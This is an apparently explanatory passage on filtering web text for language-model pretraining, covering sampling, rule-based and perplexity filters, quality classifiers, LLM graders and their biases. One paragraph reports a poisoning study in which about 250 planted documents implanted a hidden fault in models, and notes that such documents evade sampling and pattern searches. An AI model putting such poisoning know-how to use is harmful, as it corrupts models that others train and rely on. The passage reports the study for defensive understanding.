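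The sorting can also introduce errors. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) wanted native speakers to label web text in 109 languages. Speakers of small languages could not realistically read random pages until they found their own language, so the team used existing language identifiers to select most of the pages. They acknowledge that this leaves out text the tools fail to recognise. For example, a reader who samples only documents labelled as Lombard will miss any Lombard documents that a program labelled as Italian.

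### Sampling the rejected documents

A sample of the finished corpus shows which bad documents a filter let through. To find out which good documents it removed, someone has to read a sample of the rejects. If a filter rejects nine documents for every one it keeps, and 5% of the rejects are good, it removes 45 good documents for every 100 it keeps.

Kreutzer and colleagues saw a loss of this kind when they tried a better language identifier on one of the translation datasets. For Lingala, a language of Central Africa, the share of text in the right language rose from 8% to 80%, but the filter also removed half of the correct sentences. Someone who read only the remaining text would have noticed the improvement but not the missing sentences.

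Reading rejects can also show why a filter fails. Kudugunta and colleagues tried to remove suspect translations with a filter that used lists of offensive words. In 40 languages, it flagged more than 3% of documents. When the team read the rejects, they found a lot of pornography in Chinese and Korean, but in most of the other languages the filter was flagging harmless words spelled like offensive ones. Some of the lists also contained words such as "mercy" and "purity", which affected translations of the Qur'an. The team judged the filter unusable in most cases.

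Researchers can sample rejected documents only if someone has kept them. Penedo and colleagues released a version of FineWeb2 from before the quality filters were applied, so others can examine what those filters removed.

### A few hundred documents among millions

A defect can matter even if it affects only one document in a million. An October 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether someone could implant a hidden fault in a model by planting malicious documents in its training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). About 250 documents were enough for every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not.

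Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to affect. In this study, the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the number stays constant for much larger models.

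Suppose 250 such documents are in a corpus of 400 million. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 250 / 400,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.6%

A team would have to read about 1.1 million documents for an even chance of drawing one. The table shows how much one person would have to read for a 95% chance of seeing defects of different frequencies, assuming documents of 840 tokens.

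| Share of documents affected | Number in 400 million | Documents to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 million | 60 | 2.5 hours |
| 1% | 4 million | 300 | 13 hours |
| 0.1% | 400,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 0.01% | 40,000 | 30,000 | 8 months |
| 0.00006% | 250 | 4.8 million | 100 years |

These figures hold only if the reader recognises the defect on sight. A reader might not notice one planted document among thousands of odd web pages.

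### When to search the whole corpus

Sampling works well for defects that affect at least about one document in a thousand and that a reader can recognise in a single document, such as garbled text, the wrong language or spam. For rarer defects, a program has to search every document, unless the team already knows which small part of the corpus to sample.

Finding duplicates requires a search of the full corpus, even when they are common. Suppose every document in a corpus of 400 million appears exactly twice, so that half the corpus is redundant. A random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 12% chance of containing both copies of even one document. Comparing hashes across the whole corpus would find every exact pair.

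Detecting subtle differences in composition also calls for large-scale counts, because researchers often cannot tell two filtered corpora apart even after studying samples of each.

The Slovak study combined reading with searching. A random sample of 300 documents would contain about 16 pages from the content farm. After the language model identified two web-hosting domains that the farm's pages shared, a program could count all 1,408,437 documents on those domains. Šuppa and colleagues turned this and six other patterns into rules that scan all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds, using information recorded during earlier processing. They estimated that classifying every document with the language model would cost between $12,000 and $90,000.

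Interpreting the exact count still required a sample. A native speaker judged 19 documents from the two domains and found about three quarters of them defective, which implies roughly 0.7 to 1.2 million defective pages. One of the other six rules failed this check because only 1 of the 14 documents the speaker judged was defective.

A search finds only text that matches its rules. Šuppa and colleagues did not measure how many bad pages their rules missed, and someone who plants documents can avoid familiar patterns. Many faults, such as a wrong answer in fluent prose, have no telltale domain or phrase, so searching for them requires a program that can assess the text itself.

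## Building an automated quality check

Programs that assess text differ enormously in how much computation they need. The least demanding count words and punctuation marks, while the most demanding use a large language model to compare each page with written criteria. Most teams combine several methods and run the least demanding first, so the others have fewer documents to process.

### Hand-written rules

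A rule calculates a number from a document, such as its length, and drops the document if the number falls outside set limits. *Oasis* (2023), which presents a tool for building such rules, describes how people write them. They look through sample documents for a pattern that separates good text from bad, turn it into a rule, read some of the documents the rule drops, and adjust the rule.

Length limits are the simplest checks. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on models small enough for phones, keeps documents of 50 to 100,000 words. Repetition rules catch templates and spam. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes one that dates from DeepMind's Gopher model. It splits each document into lines, paragraphs or short runs of words and drops the document if too many of these pieces are duplicates.

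Other rules look for particular words. Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "to". Almost all English prose contains several, but a list of search keywords may contain none, so a rule can require a minimum number. Each language needs its own list, and NVIDIA's documentation for its data software gives sample lists of nine English and ten Spanish stop words. A blocklist names websites or words that a team wants to exclude. FineWeb excludes a list of adult sites, and C4 excludes every page containing a word from a "bad words" list, a rule that also removes harmless pages.

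Penedo and colleagues chose rules more systematically. They computed more than 50 statistics for the poor remnant of the 2013 snapshot from their deduplication experiment and for a better version of the same snapshot, then looked for ranges of values that were more common in the poor version. For example, the poor version had many more documents in which fewer than 12% of lines ended with punctuation. This gave them 16 candidate rules. They tested these by training small models on 28 billion tokens each, and kept three of the rules.

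| FineWeb drops a document if | Share of tokens removed |
|---|---|
| at most 12% of its lines end with punctuation | 10.14% |
| at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.47% |
| at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.73% |

Together the three rules removed about 22% of tokens, less than C4's punctuation rule alone, and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

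The beekeeper's article would pass all three rules because it consists of ordinary paragraphs. A song with a chorus could fail the second, and a poem in short lines could fail the third. *Oasis* warns that no set of rules works for every source and language. Rules also measure only the form of a text, so they would not catch the error if the beekeeper had written that honeybees spend the winter asleep underground.

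### Perplexity under a model of trusted text

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, the product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10. If the last token were less surprising, with a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 5.6. A model trained only on text that a team trusts gives low perplexity to similar text and high perplexity to most other text.

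Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, turned perplexity into a widely used filter. They trained a small model for each of 48 languages on Wikipedia text in that language. Each model predicts a token from only the four before it, which makes it fast enough for web-scale use. They then calculated each page's perplexity under the model for its language and sorted the pages into three groups of equal size, called head, middle and tail. Each language had its own cut-off points because the models had learned from very different amounts of Wikipedia text.

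To check the sorting, the team trained word representations on each third of the English pages and tested them on analogy questions such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?" Accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. News articles and other well-written text were mostly in the head. Keyword lists, which had passed the earlier steps, had high perplexity.

Some good text also had high perplexity because its vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's. Wenzek and colleagues mention blog comments written the way people speak and specialist forums full of jargon. They deleted nothing on the basis of perplexity, since the high-perplexity text might be useful for some purposes. Others were less cautious and kept only low-perplexity text in the multilingual corpus CC-100.

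Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether a text is harmful, because a hateful article can be as fluent as an encyclopedia entry. *What's in the Box?* (2021) compared the perplexity of a sample of web pages with the results of several detectors for undesirable content and found low correlations with all of them. *Perplexed by Quality* (2022) therefore trained a model on harmful pages instead and treated low perplexity as a warning sign.

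Leftover HTML tags can distort perplexity scores. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested filters on pages from crawler tarpits, programs that trap AI companies' web crawlers by serving them machine-made gibberish. With the tags still in place, 68.1% of the pages from one tarpit passed a perplexity filter, because tags are highly predictable. After an extractor removed the tags, only 1.2% passed. Real pipelines extract the text first, so they would catch almost all of this gibberish. But text from Poison Fountain, another source aimed at AI crawlers, was more predictable to two larger language models than FineWeb's ordinary web pages, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a text is safe to train on.

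Rules and perplexity seem to catch different faults. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a three-trillion-token open corpus, used perplexity to sort its web pages by similarity to Wikipedia: 21.9% were high, 28.5% medium and 49.6% low. The paper reports, with surprise, that applying the hand-written rules left these proportions unchanged.

### Classifiers trained on a reference set

A perplexity filter uses only examples of good text. A quality classifier also learns from ordinary web pages, so it can pick out what distinguishes the two. Training one takes a few steps:

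1. The team chooses a reference set of documents it considers good.
2. It draws a similar number of random pages from the raw crawl.
3. A small model learns to tell the two sets apart.
4. The model gives every page in the corpus a score between 0 and 1, and the team keeps the pages above a threshold.

Many teams use fastText, a simple program that represents a document by averaging the numbers assigned to its words and short phrases. It needs no specialised chips. In *CCNet*, a fastText language identifier processed 1,000 documents a second on one processor core, and a quality classifier of the same design should run at a similar speed.

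If the two training sets are the same size, the score of a perfectly trained classifier would be

score = r / (r + c)

where r is how common a given kind of text is in the reference set and c is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose first-person hobby writing is a tenth as common in the reference set as on the web. The beekeeper's post would then score about 0.09, however good it was. The random pages also include many good ones, which the classifier learns to treat as examples of ordinary web text.

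The choice of reference set therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's reference set for GPT-3 combined Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts that had scored at least three points in user votes. The RedPajama corpus used a classifier that separated Wikipedia-like pages from random ones. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a way to test candidate documents for the reference set by adding them to the last steps of a nearly trained model's training and measuring how much the model improves. This takes much less computation than training a new model for each candidate.

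Classifiers can make a large difference to the finished model. *DataComp-LM* used one to build a corpus called DCLM. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on DCLM scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and used 40% less computation than the previous best. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the main finding of *DataComp-LM* was that filtering with a model was the most important factor in building a good training set.

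Su, Kong and colleagues point out in *Nemotron-CC* that the filtering for DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, a corpus described below, removed about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for models that train on 15 trillion tokens. They combined several classifiers, relied less on hand-written rules, and had a language model rephrase some of the text. The resulting corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are machine-written. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, it matches DCLM on MMLU and has four times as many unique tokens of real text.

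Heavy filtering may also help larger models less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared models trained on a pool of web text with others trained on filtered versions of it. As model size increased, models trained on the full pool overtook the others at predicting text, and the full pool gave the best result for a model with a billion parameters. A model of that size is still small by current standards, and predicting text is only one measure of a model.

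### Language models as graders

A large language model can grade a document against written criteria without a reference set. FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues released in 2024, is the standard example. To find educational pages, they asked Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to grade each page from 0 to 5.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses an earlier set of grading instructions, adding only the language of the page. The grader adds up points one at a time. A page earns the first point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts. It earns the second for touching on education-related matters, even if the writing is superficial or disorganised. The third requires text suitable for teaching that introduces key ideas from school curricula. The fifth is for outstanding pages, perfectly suited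 to teaching at primary or grade school.

Penedo and colleagues tried several formats, and this additive scale worked best. They specified school-level knowledge to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. The beekeeper's post would probably earn the first point and perhaps the second. The third would depend on how the grader interpreted "key concepts relevant to school curricula".

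Grading every page this way would have cost far too much, so Penedo and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the large one, a technique known as distillation. Llama graded 460,000 random pages from a single snapshot, and an existing embedding model turned each of those pages into a list of numbers reflecting its content. The team then fitted a linear regression, which predicts Llama's grade by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. They used 410,000 pages to set the weights and the other 50,000 to check the predictions.

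The team rounded each predicted grade to a whole number and kept pages with at least 3. At that threshold the small model had an F1 score of 82% on the 50,000 pages. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were both 82%, for example, 18% of the pages the classifier kept would have had a grade below 3 from Llama, and the classifier would have missed 18% of the pages that Llama graded 3 or higher. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of H100 time, or about 31 days on eight H100s.

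*GneissWeb* (2025) reports that the corpus contains 1.3 trillion tokens with a minimum grade of 3 and 5.4 trillion with a minimum of 2. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it gave the best balance between scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning and scores on tests of other abilities, such as completing descriptions of everyday events. In their comparison, training a 1.71-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

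Other teams have adapted the method. For *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German text, researchers used a newer Llama model to grade 500,000 documents separately for coherence, information value and educational quality, then trained a small model for each criterion. The large model read up to 4,096 tokens of a document, but the small ones read only the first 1,024, so a long page with a good opening could score well even if the rest was poor. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on English and French models, gives an F1 score of 75.11% for its small classifier. This score is not directly comparable with FineWeb-Edu's because the two projects used different quality labels.

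A distilled classifier can copy the large model's mistakes and add its own. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that people using the FineWeb-Edu criteria scored pages 0.77 points lower on average than the model did. The study picked pages whose scores changed most when a model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia, so the gap may not be typical.

### Generative Curation

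In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) gives the large model the raw HTML of a page and a written specification of useful training text, and the model either turns the page into clean text or discards it. This replaces both the extraction program and the filters. In principle, such a model could delete the menu and adverts from the beekeeper's page while keeping the formula for sugar syrup.

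Liang applied the method to a fixed pool of Common Crawl pages and got 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's method produced and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted text in two sets of tests. The unit was bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The new method gave better results than both of the others, by up to 12.9%, which would take a model from 0.80 bits per byte to about 0.70.

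These figures imply that Nemotron-CC's method produced about ten times as many tokens as DCLM's, but NVIDIA reports four times as many. NVIDIA counts only unique tokens of real text, which may explain some of the gap.

Running a large model on every web page would again take too much compute, so Liang distilled it into a cascade of three small models: a fastText classifier, a 26-million-parameter transformer, and a 68-million-parameter version of BERT, an older type of language model. In a cascade, each model handles the easy cases and passes the rest to a slower one. If the first discarded 60% of pages and the second discarded half of the remainder, the third would process only a fifth of all pages.

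The cascade agreed with the large model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or drop a page. Liang used it to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, which lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger test models. The cascade may have done better than the large model it copies because it needs less compute, so it can be run on many more pages and find more good text. All these results come from fairly small models and measure only text prediction, so they don't settle which corpus would be best for a leading model.

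### What 5.4% disagreement means for billions of documents

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes an open project that began with 18.71 billion documents. In a collection that size, a 5.4% disagreement rate between a cascade and its large model would affect about a billion documents.

How much these disagreements matter depends partly on how many documents the large model keeps. Suppose it keeps 20%, or 3.74 billion, and the disagreements fall equally in both directions. The cascade would then drop about 505 million documents, or 13.5%, of those the large model keeps, and keep another 505 million that the large model drops. If the large model kept only 10%, the 505 million wrongly dropped documents would be 27% of those it keeps. At that rate, a program that dropped every document would agree with the large model 90% of the time.

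The disagreements may also be concentrated in certain kinds of documents. Suppose personal writing about hobbies made up 2% of the 3.74 billion documents that the large model kept. If the cascade dropped all 75 million of these pages, its agreement rate would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. The cascade could therefore lose a whole category of text and still have an overall agreement rate of 94.6%. To rule that out, a team would have to measure agreement separately for each kind of document.

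Agreement also doesn't show whether the large model was right, since the small and large models can share a bias, just as human reviewers can. In some of the disagreements, the small models may have made the better decision.

### The cost of judging a million documents

The table compares the cost of judging a million documents once each and of judging all of FineWeb. The costs are based on an assumed length of 840 tokens per document, which gives FineWeb about 18 billion documents.

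| Method | Assumptions | Cost per million documents | Cost for FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20,000 tokens an hour at $20 an hour | $840,000 | $15 billion |
| Large language model | 1,200 tokens read per document, including the criteria, at $0.50 per million, and 100 tokens written at $3 per million | $900 | $16 million |
| Small classifier | FineWeb-Edu's 6,000 chip-hours at $3 an hour | $1 | $18,000 |
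| Perplexity filter | 3.2 processor-core hours at $0.05 an hour | $0.16 | $2,900 |

The price of $3 an hour is close to the $2.90 per chip-hour that Vergnes paid to rent eight newer chips for 43 hours (*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, 2026). The perplexity figure uses the processing speeds in *CCNet* and excludes the time spent removing duplicates and identifying languages. The wages and the other prices are assumptions.

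Reading a million documents would take a person 42,000 hours, or 21 working years. Having a second person read each one would double the hours. The small classifier needs about 20 minutes on one chip. Training it adds little expense, since grading 460,000 pages at the rate in the table would cost about $400.

The large model's cost is the least certain because it depends on which model is used, the length of the instructions and how much the model writes before giving a grade. The Slovak study's estimate works out at about $450 to $3,400 per million documents. *LittleLearner* (2026), which selected text suitable for young schoolchildren, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million, or about $30,000 per million documents at 840 tokens each. Even the lowest of these figures is hundreds of times the cost of the small classifier.

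### Where human judgement remains

People still decide what counts as good, partly through the grading criteria, even though no one reads most of the documents. Penedo and colleagues made an editorial decision when they asked for school-level knowledge, and their classifier applied it to about 18 billion documents. Other teams then reused the same instructions for German and many other languages. The *LittleLearner* team started from the Common Core, a set of American school standards, and chose to be strict. Its filter let through almost nothing above the intended school level, but it kept only 35% to 42% of the suitable documents in two tests.

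Programs can now write some of the criteria. *MetaCurate* (2026) describes a system that selects records of AI agents doing programming tasks. The system starts with one general criterion and repeatedly revises it, using a language model's preferences between pairs of examples to compare versions. In one test, a model trained on the 1,000 records the system selected scored 64.0%, compared with 61.7% for a random selection of the same size and 63.1% for all 4,286 records. People still chose the starting criterion, the model that made the comparisons and the benchmark that defined success.

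A classifier trained on a reference set reflects the judgement of whoever chose the documents, who may not be the developers. The Reddit users whose votes shaped WebText were choosing links they liked, and did not know they were helping to define good writing for GPT-3.

These decisions can also spread from one corpus to another. The *MobileLLM-R2* team did not train its own quality classifier, but its sources include DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, so its models learned from text that other teams' classifiers had selected. Held's project combined 152 open datasets, but most of the text came from a handful of developers.

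People also label the gold set, the carefully checked documents that a team uses to test its filter. FineWeb-Edu measured its F1 score on 50,000 pages graded by Llama rather than by people, so those pages were not a gold set. Gold sets are usually much smaller. If a team used 500 documents to test a filter for 18.71 billion, each would represent about 37 million, and one wrong label would change the measured accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

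## Testing an automated check before relying on it

Before running a filter on billions of documents, a team can test it on a few hundred that people have labelled. Good results on this test are necessary but not sufficient, because the filter may still fail on the web if the text it looks for is much rarer there, or if it responds to style more than content. Text that people approve of also does not always produce a better model.

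### Precision and recall on a gold set

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 documents for a gold set and judged 500 of them good. A filter keeps 480 of the 1,000, including 450 of the good ones. Its precision, the share of kept documents that are good, is 450/480, or about 94%. Its recall, the share of good documents it keeps, is 450/500, or 90%. Raising the filter's threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, so these figures apply only to the threshold the team tested.

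Overall figures can hide a failure on one kind of text. Suppose 25 of the 500 good documents are in a regional dialect, and the filter keeps 10 of those and 440 of the other 475. Its overall recall is 90%, but its recall is 40% for dialect and 93% for everything else. With only 25 dialect documents, the margin of error on that 40% is about 19 percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take about 100 dialect documents, so a gold set needs stratified sampling too, with extra documents from small groups.

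Ali and colleagues chose their 511 documents in a similar way. They took 100 at each grade from 0 to 4 and all 11 available at grade 5, because a random sample would have contained very few high grades. They had the documents machine-translated into 35 European languages and compared their small classifiers' scores with the human ones in each. The classifiers did well in most languages but noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, which an average over all 35 would have hidden. Every document began as an English web page, so the test does not measure how well the classifiers judge text originally written in Irish or Basque.

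The team measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how people and a program order the documents. F1 counts a grade of 4 instead of 5 as just as wrong as a grade of 0 instead of 5. It also penalises a grader that is consistently one point too strict, although moving the threshold would correct that. Gemma-3-27B, one of the large models they tested, was the best at ranking documents but relatively poor at matching the exact grades.

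A gold set also needs to resemble the text the filter will process. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a report on an Arabic model, tested several fastText classifiers on human-labelled pages in two formats. The classifier that did best on text extracted with trafilatura did less well on Common Crawl's plain-text version.

Testing a language detector on clean text can overstate how well it works on web text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran eight detectors on several test sets, including the web lines that native speakers had labelled. All eight had lower F1 scores on the web lines than on professionally translated sentences. The score of GlotLID, the detector with the widest coverage, fell from 96.5% to 68.6%. Franc scored 95.9% on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which were in its training data, and 61.3% on the web lines. The test sets cover different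 languages, which may explain part of these gaps. However, the web scores may be too high, since three of the eight detectors were used to help select the lines.

### How prevalence changes precision

A detector's precision depends on how common its target is. Take a detector for one language that has 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pages in other languages. The table shows its results on a million pages.

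| How common the language is | Pages in the language | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 page in 10 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 900 | 99% |
| 1 page in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 page in 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 page in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. When the language is rare, there are simply far more pages that it could wrongly accept. If x is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

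precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

The formula comes from Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, who ran into the problem at Google while collecting web text in hundreds of languages. On clean test text with equal amounts of each language, their detector had a median F1 of 96.8%. They then ran it on about 100 billion web documents and asked speakers fluent in each language, or in a closely related one, to read samples. For the median language they checked, 5.5% of the sentences were in the right language.

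Rarity was only part of the cause. Their detector recognised languages by short sequences of letters, and "essa" is one of the most common in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. Half of the text it labelled as Oromo was English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times. A clean test set would not reveal this systematic error because ordinary English sentences rarely repeat the word. Caswell and colleagues raised precision for Oromo from 5% to 78% by dropping sentences in which fewer than 20% of the words were on a list of known Oromo words, but the same method left precision for Swiss German at 2%.

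Detectors have improved since 2020. In tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GlotLID's average false-positive rate was 0.1% over 76 widely supported languages and 0.006% over 1,351. At the lower rate, and with 99% recall, precision for a language found on one page in 10,000 would be 62%. But for most rare languages, the test text came from the Bible, as did most of GlotLID's training text. An average rate is also a poor guide for a language with a much more common relative. For Nigerian Pidgin, the important figure is how often the detector mistakes English for Pidgin.

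If a language appears on one page in 10,000, a detector with 99% recall needs a false-positive rate of about 0.0011% to reach 90% precision. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would mean running the detector on some 270,000 pages in other languages without a single false positive. Reading 100 random pages from the detector's output is much easier, and measures precision directly to within ten points. To measure recall, the team still needs pages known to be in the language.

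Quality classifiers have the same problem when a gold set contains a larger share of good documents than the web does. The filter in the first example kept 30 of the 500 bad documents, a false-positive rate of 6%. If only 10% of pages in the crawl are good, its precision will fall from 94% on the gold set to 62.5% on the crawl.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

A classifier meant to judge content should give similar scores to two versions of a document that contain the same information. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested this on 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia. The rewrite had to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They scored both versions with three educational-quality classifiers,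 one from FineWeb-Edu and two that NVIDIA developed for Nemotron-CC.

| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| NVIDIA, trained on Mixtral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NVIDIA, trained on Nemotron's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 |

An increase of 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale that runs to 5 moved many pages over the threshold. The paper's abstract reports that FineWeb-Edu's classifier reversed its decision on about 7% of documents. The results section gives 6% for that classifier at a threshold of 3, and 5% and just over 7% for the other two. By comparison, FineWeb-Edu contains only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

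Informal writing could gain much more than the average. A chatty review of a chocolate and rose tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76 after "I" was changed to "a user" and a heading was added. A lesson plan on binary code, which already scored 4.17, hardly changed. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. The beekeeper's post would probably score higher too if someone rewrote it as an impersonal article on wintering hives, even though the article would contain no new information about bees.

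Some of the increase may be legitimate. The grading criteria reward clear organisation, and a rewrite can remove clutter that would distract a student. The rewriting model may also have changed some facts. A team could separate these effects by having people grade both versions of a page without knowing which was the original.

The problem seems to come partly from the large models whose grades the classifiers learned to predict, since human graders were on average 0.77 points stricter than Llama on 100 documents picked for large score changes.

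The same kind of test works for other traits that should not matter, such as length. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple, 2026) describes a classifier that gave short documents higher scores. Its reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of questions with machine-written answers, and the OpenOrca examples were shorter than typical web pages. The bias remained when the researchers changed which OpenOrca examples they used, but disappeared when they chose random web pages of similar length for the other half of the classifier's training data.

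### What a classifier's score measures

The formula r / (r + c) for a perfectly trained classifier's score follows from Bayes' rule. Nait Saada and colleagues call the reference set high-quality (HQ) and the crawl low-quality (LQ). Let p_HQ(x) and p_LQ(x) be the probabilities of drawing document x from each. With equal numbers of training documents from both, the probability that x came from the reference set is

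score(x) = ½p_HQ(x) / (½p_HQ(x) + ½p_LQ(x)) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives t / (t + 1), where t is the ratio p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x). The ranking therefore depends only on how much more common a document's type is in the reference set than in the crawl.

Suppose news reports make up 10% of both sets, while step-by-step answers to questions make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the crawl. News reports score 0.5 and the answers score 0.91, although the reference set contains ten times as many news reports. A filter with a high threshold would keep the answers and drop the news. The filter favors text that is more common in the reference set than in the crawl, so the text it keeps can be quite different from the reference set as a whole.

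### Training a model on the result

The most direct test of a filter is to train a model on the text it selects. The other tests cannot replace this one, since the filter in *DataComp-LM* that best matched human judgments did not produce the best model. The fastText classifiers that led to the best and worst models also matched human judgments about equally well, so their scores on the gold set could not have shown which would lead to the better model.

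Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on filtered parts of RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus. They built classifiers from five reference sets and varied the share of documents each classifier kept. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test, though with a mathematical reference set accuracy fell again at the strictest settings.

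They also measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on the reference set. If the filter were finding text like the reference set, the loss should have kept falling as the filter became stricter. It did so only for ARC-Easy. For the other four reference sets, the loss fell at first and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, a collection of specialist web text, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

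To see why, the team sorted KnowledgePile into ten groups by the classifier's scores. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top group and rose sharply on the bottom one, which most resembled ordinary web pages. The classifier was in effect filtering the reference set too, and the part it scored highly happened to be closer to the benchmark questions. A method designed to match the whole of OpenOrca gave a lower loss on OpenOrca but a worse benchmark score.

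This can make filtered text more useful than the reference set. In another experiment, the researchers ranked the crawl with an OpenOrca classifier and used the top 20% as a new reference set. A model trained on this set, which was large enough to avoid repeating any text, scored 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier on the new set and used it to select the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on that selection scored 53.8%.

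Higher benchmark scores did not mean that the classifier had ranked documents by general quality. The team first tested a case with an obvious quality ranking by shuffling the tokens in some documents. Models trained on corpora with less shuffled text were mostly better at predicting the more heavily shuffled corpora than models trained on those corpora. The classifier's score bands showed no such ranking. Models trained on some middle-scoring bands predicted the top 5% of documents better than a model trained on that 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse and recommend using filters mainly to remove bad text rather than to select a small set of the best.

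### Filters tuned to benchmarks

A filter can pass every test in this section and still be biased if the tests favour the same kinds of text as the filter. Suppose a team tries ten classifiers, trains a small model on each one's selection and adopts the classifier whose model does best on school and university exams. That classifier will probably favour textbook-like explanations. People who label a gold set for educational value will approve of them too, and the benchmark result will be good because the team chose the classifier for it. The filter could remove nearly all first-person writing without lowering any of the scores, because no exam question depends on it. Exam scores might even rise, since more of the model's training text would resemble exam material.

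An experiment in *Gaperon* suggests that popular classifiers favour exam-like text. The researchers hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents and had four classifiers rank the whole collection. The DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in its top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked these questions high. The classifier the team had built for its own models, meant to reward general qualities such as accuracy and clear writing, did not favour them.

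The likely reason is the choice of reference set. The DCLM classifier learned to recognise machine-written instruction examples and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Both usually have a short question and a direct answer, like an exam.

A filter that keeps only the top-ranked 5% of web text makes any leaked benchmark question it keeps about 20 times as common in the training text. *Gaperon* found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which used the DCLM classifier, compared with 1% for OLMo 1, which used a different classifier. The two corpora also differed in other ways, and some matches were uninformative phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" Several models did better on the matched questions, but those questions may also have been easier.

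Filters that avoid exam-like text may lower benchmark scores. The Gaperon models did worse than the team had hoped on MMLU and other benchmarks, although limited resources and several training choices may also have contributed. A benchmark score alone cannot show whether a competing filter selected more useful text or just more text that resembles the test.

Using a wider range of benchmarks helps in choosing a filter's threshold. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested one classifier at increasingly strict thresholds. On most tasks with a clear trend, performance rose and then fell, and the best threshold varied from task to task. The paper attributes the decline to the gap between what the classifier measures and what makes a document useful. A team that tested only one task could have chosen a threshold that was too strict for the others.

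### What proxy runs can and cannot predict

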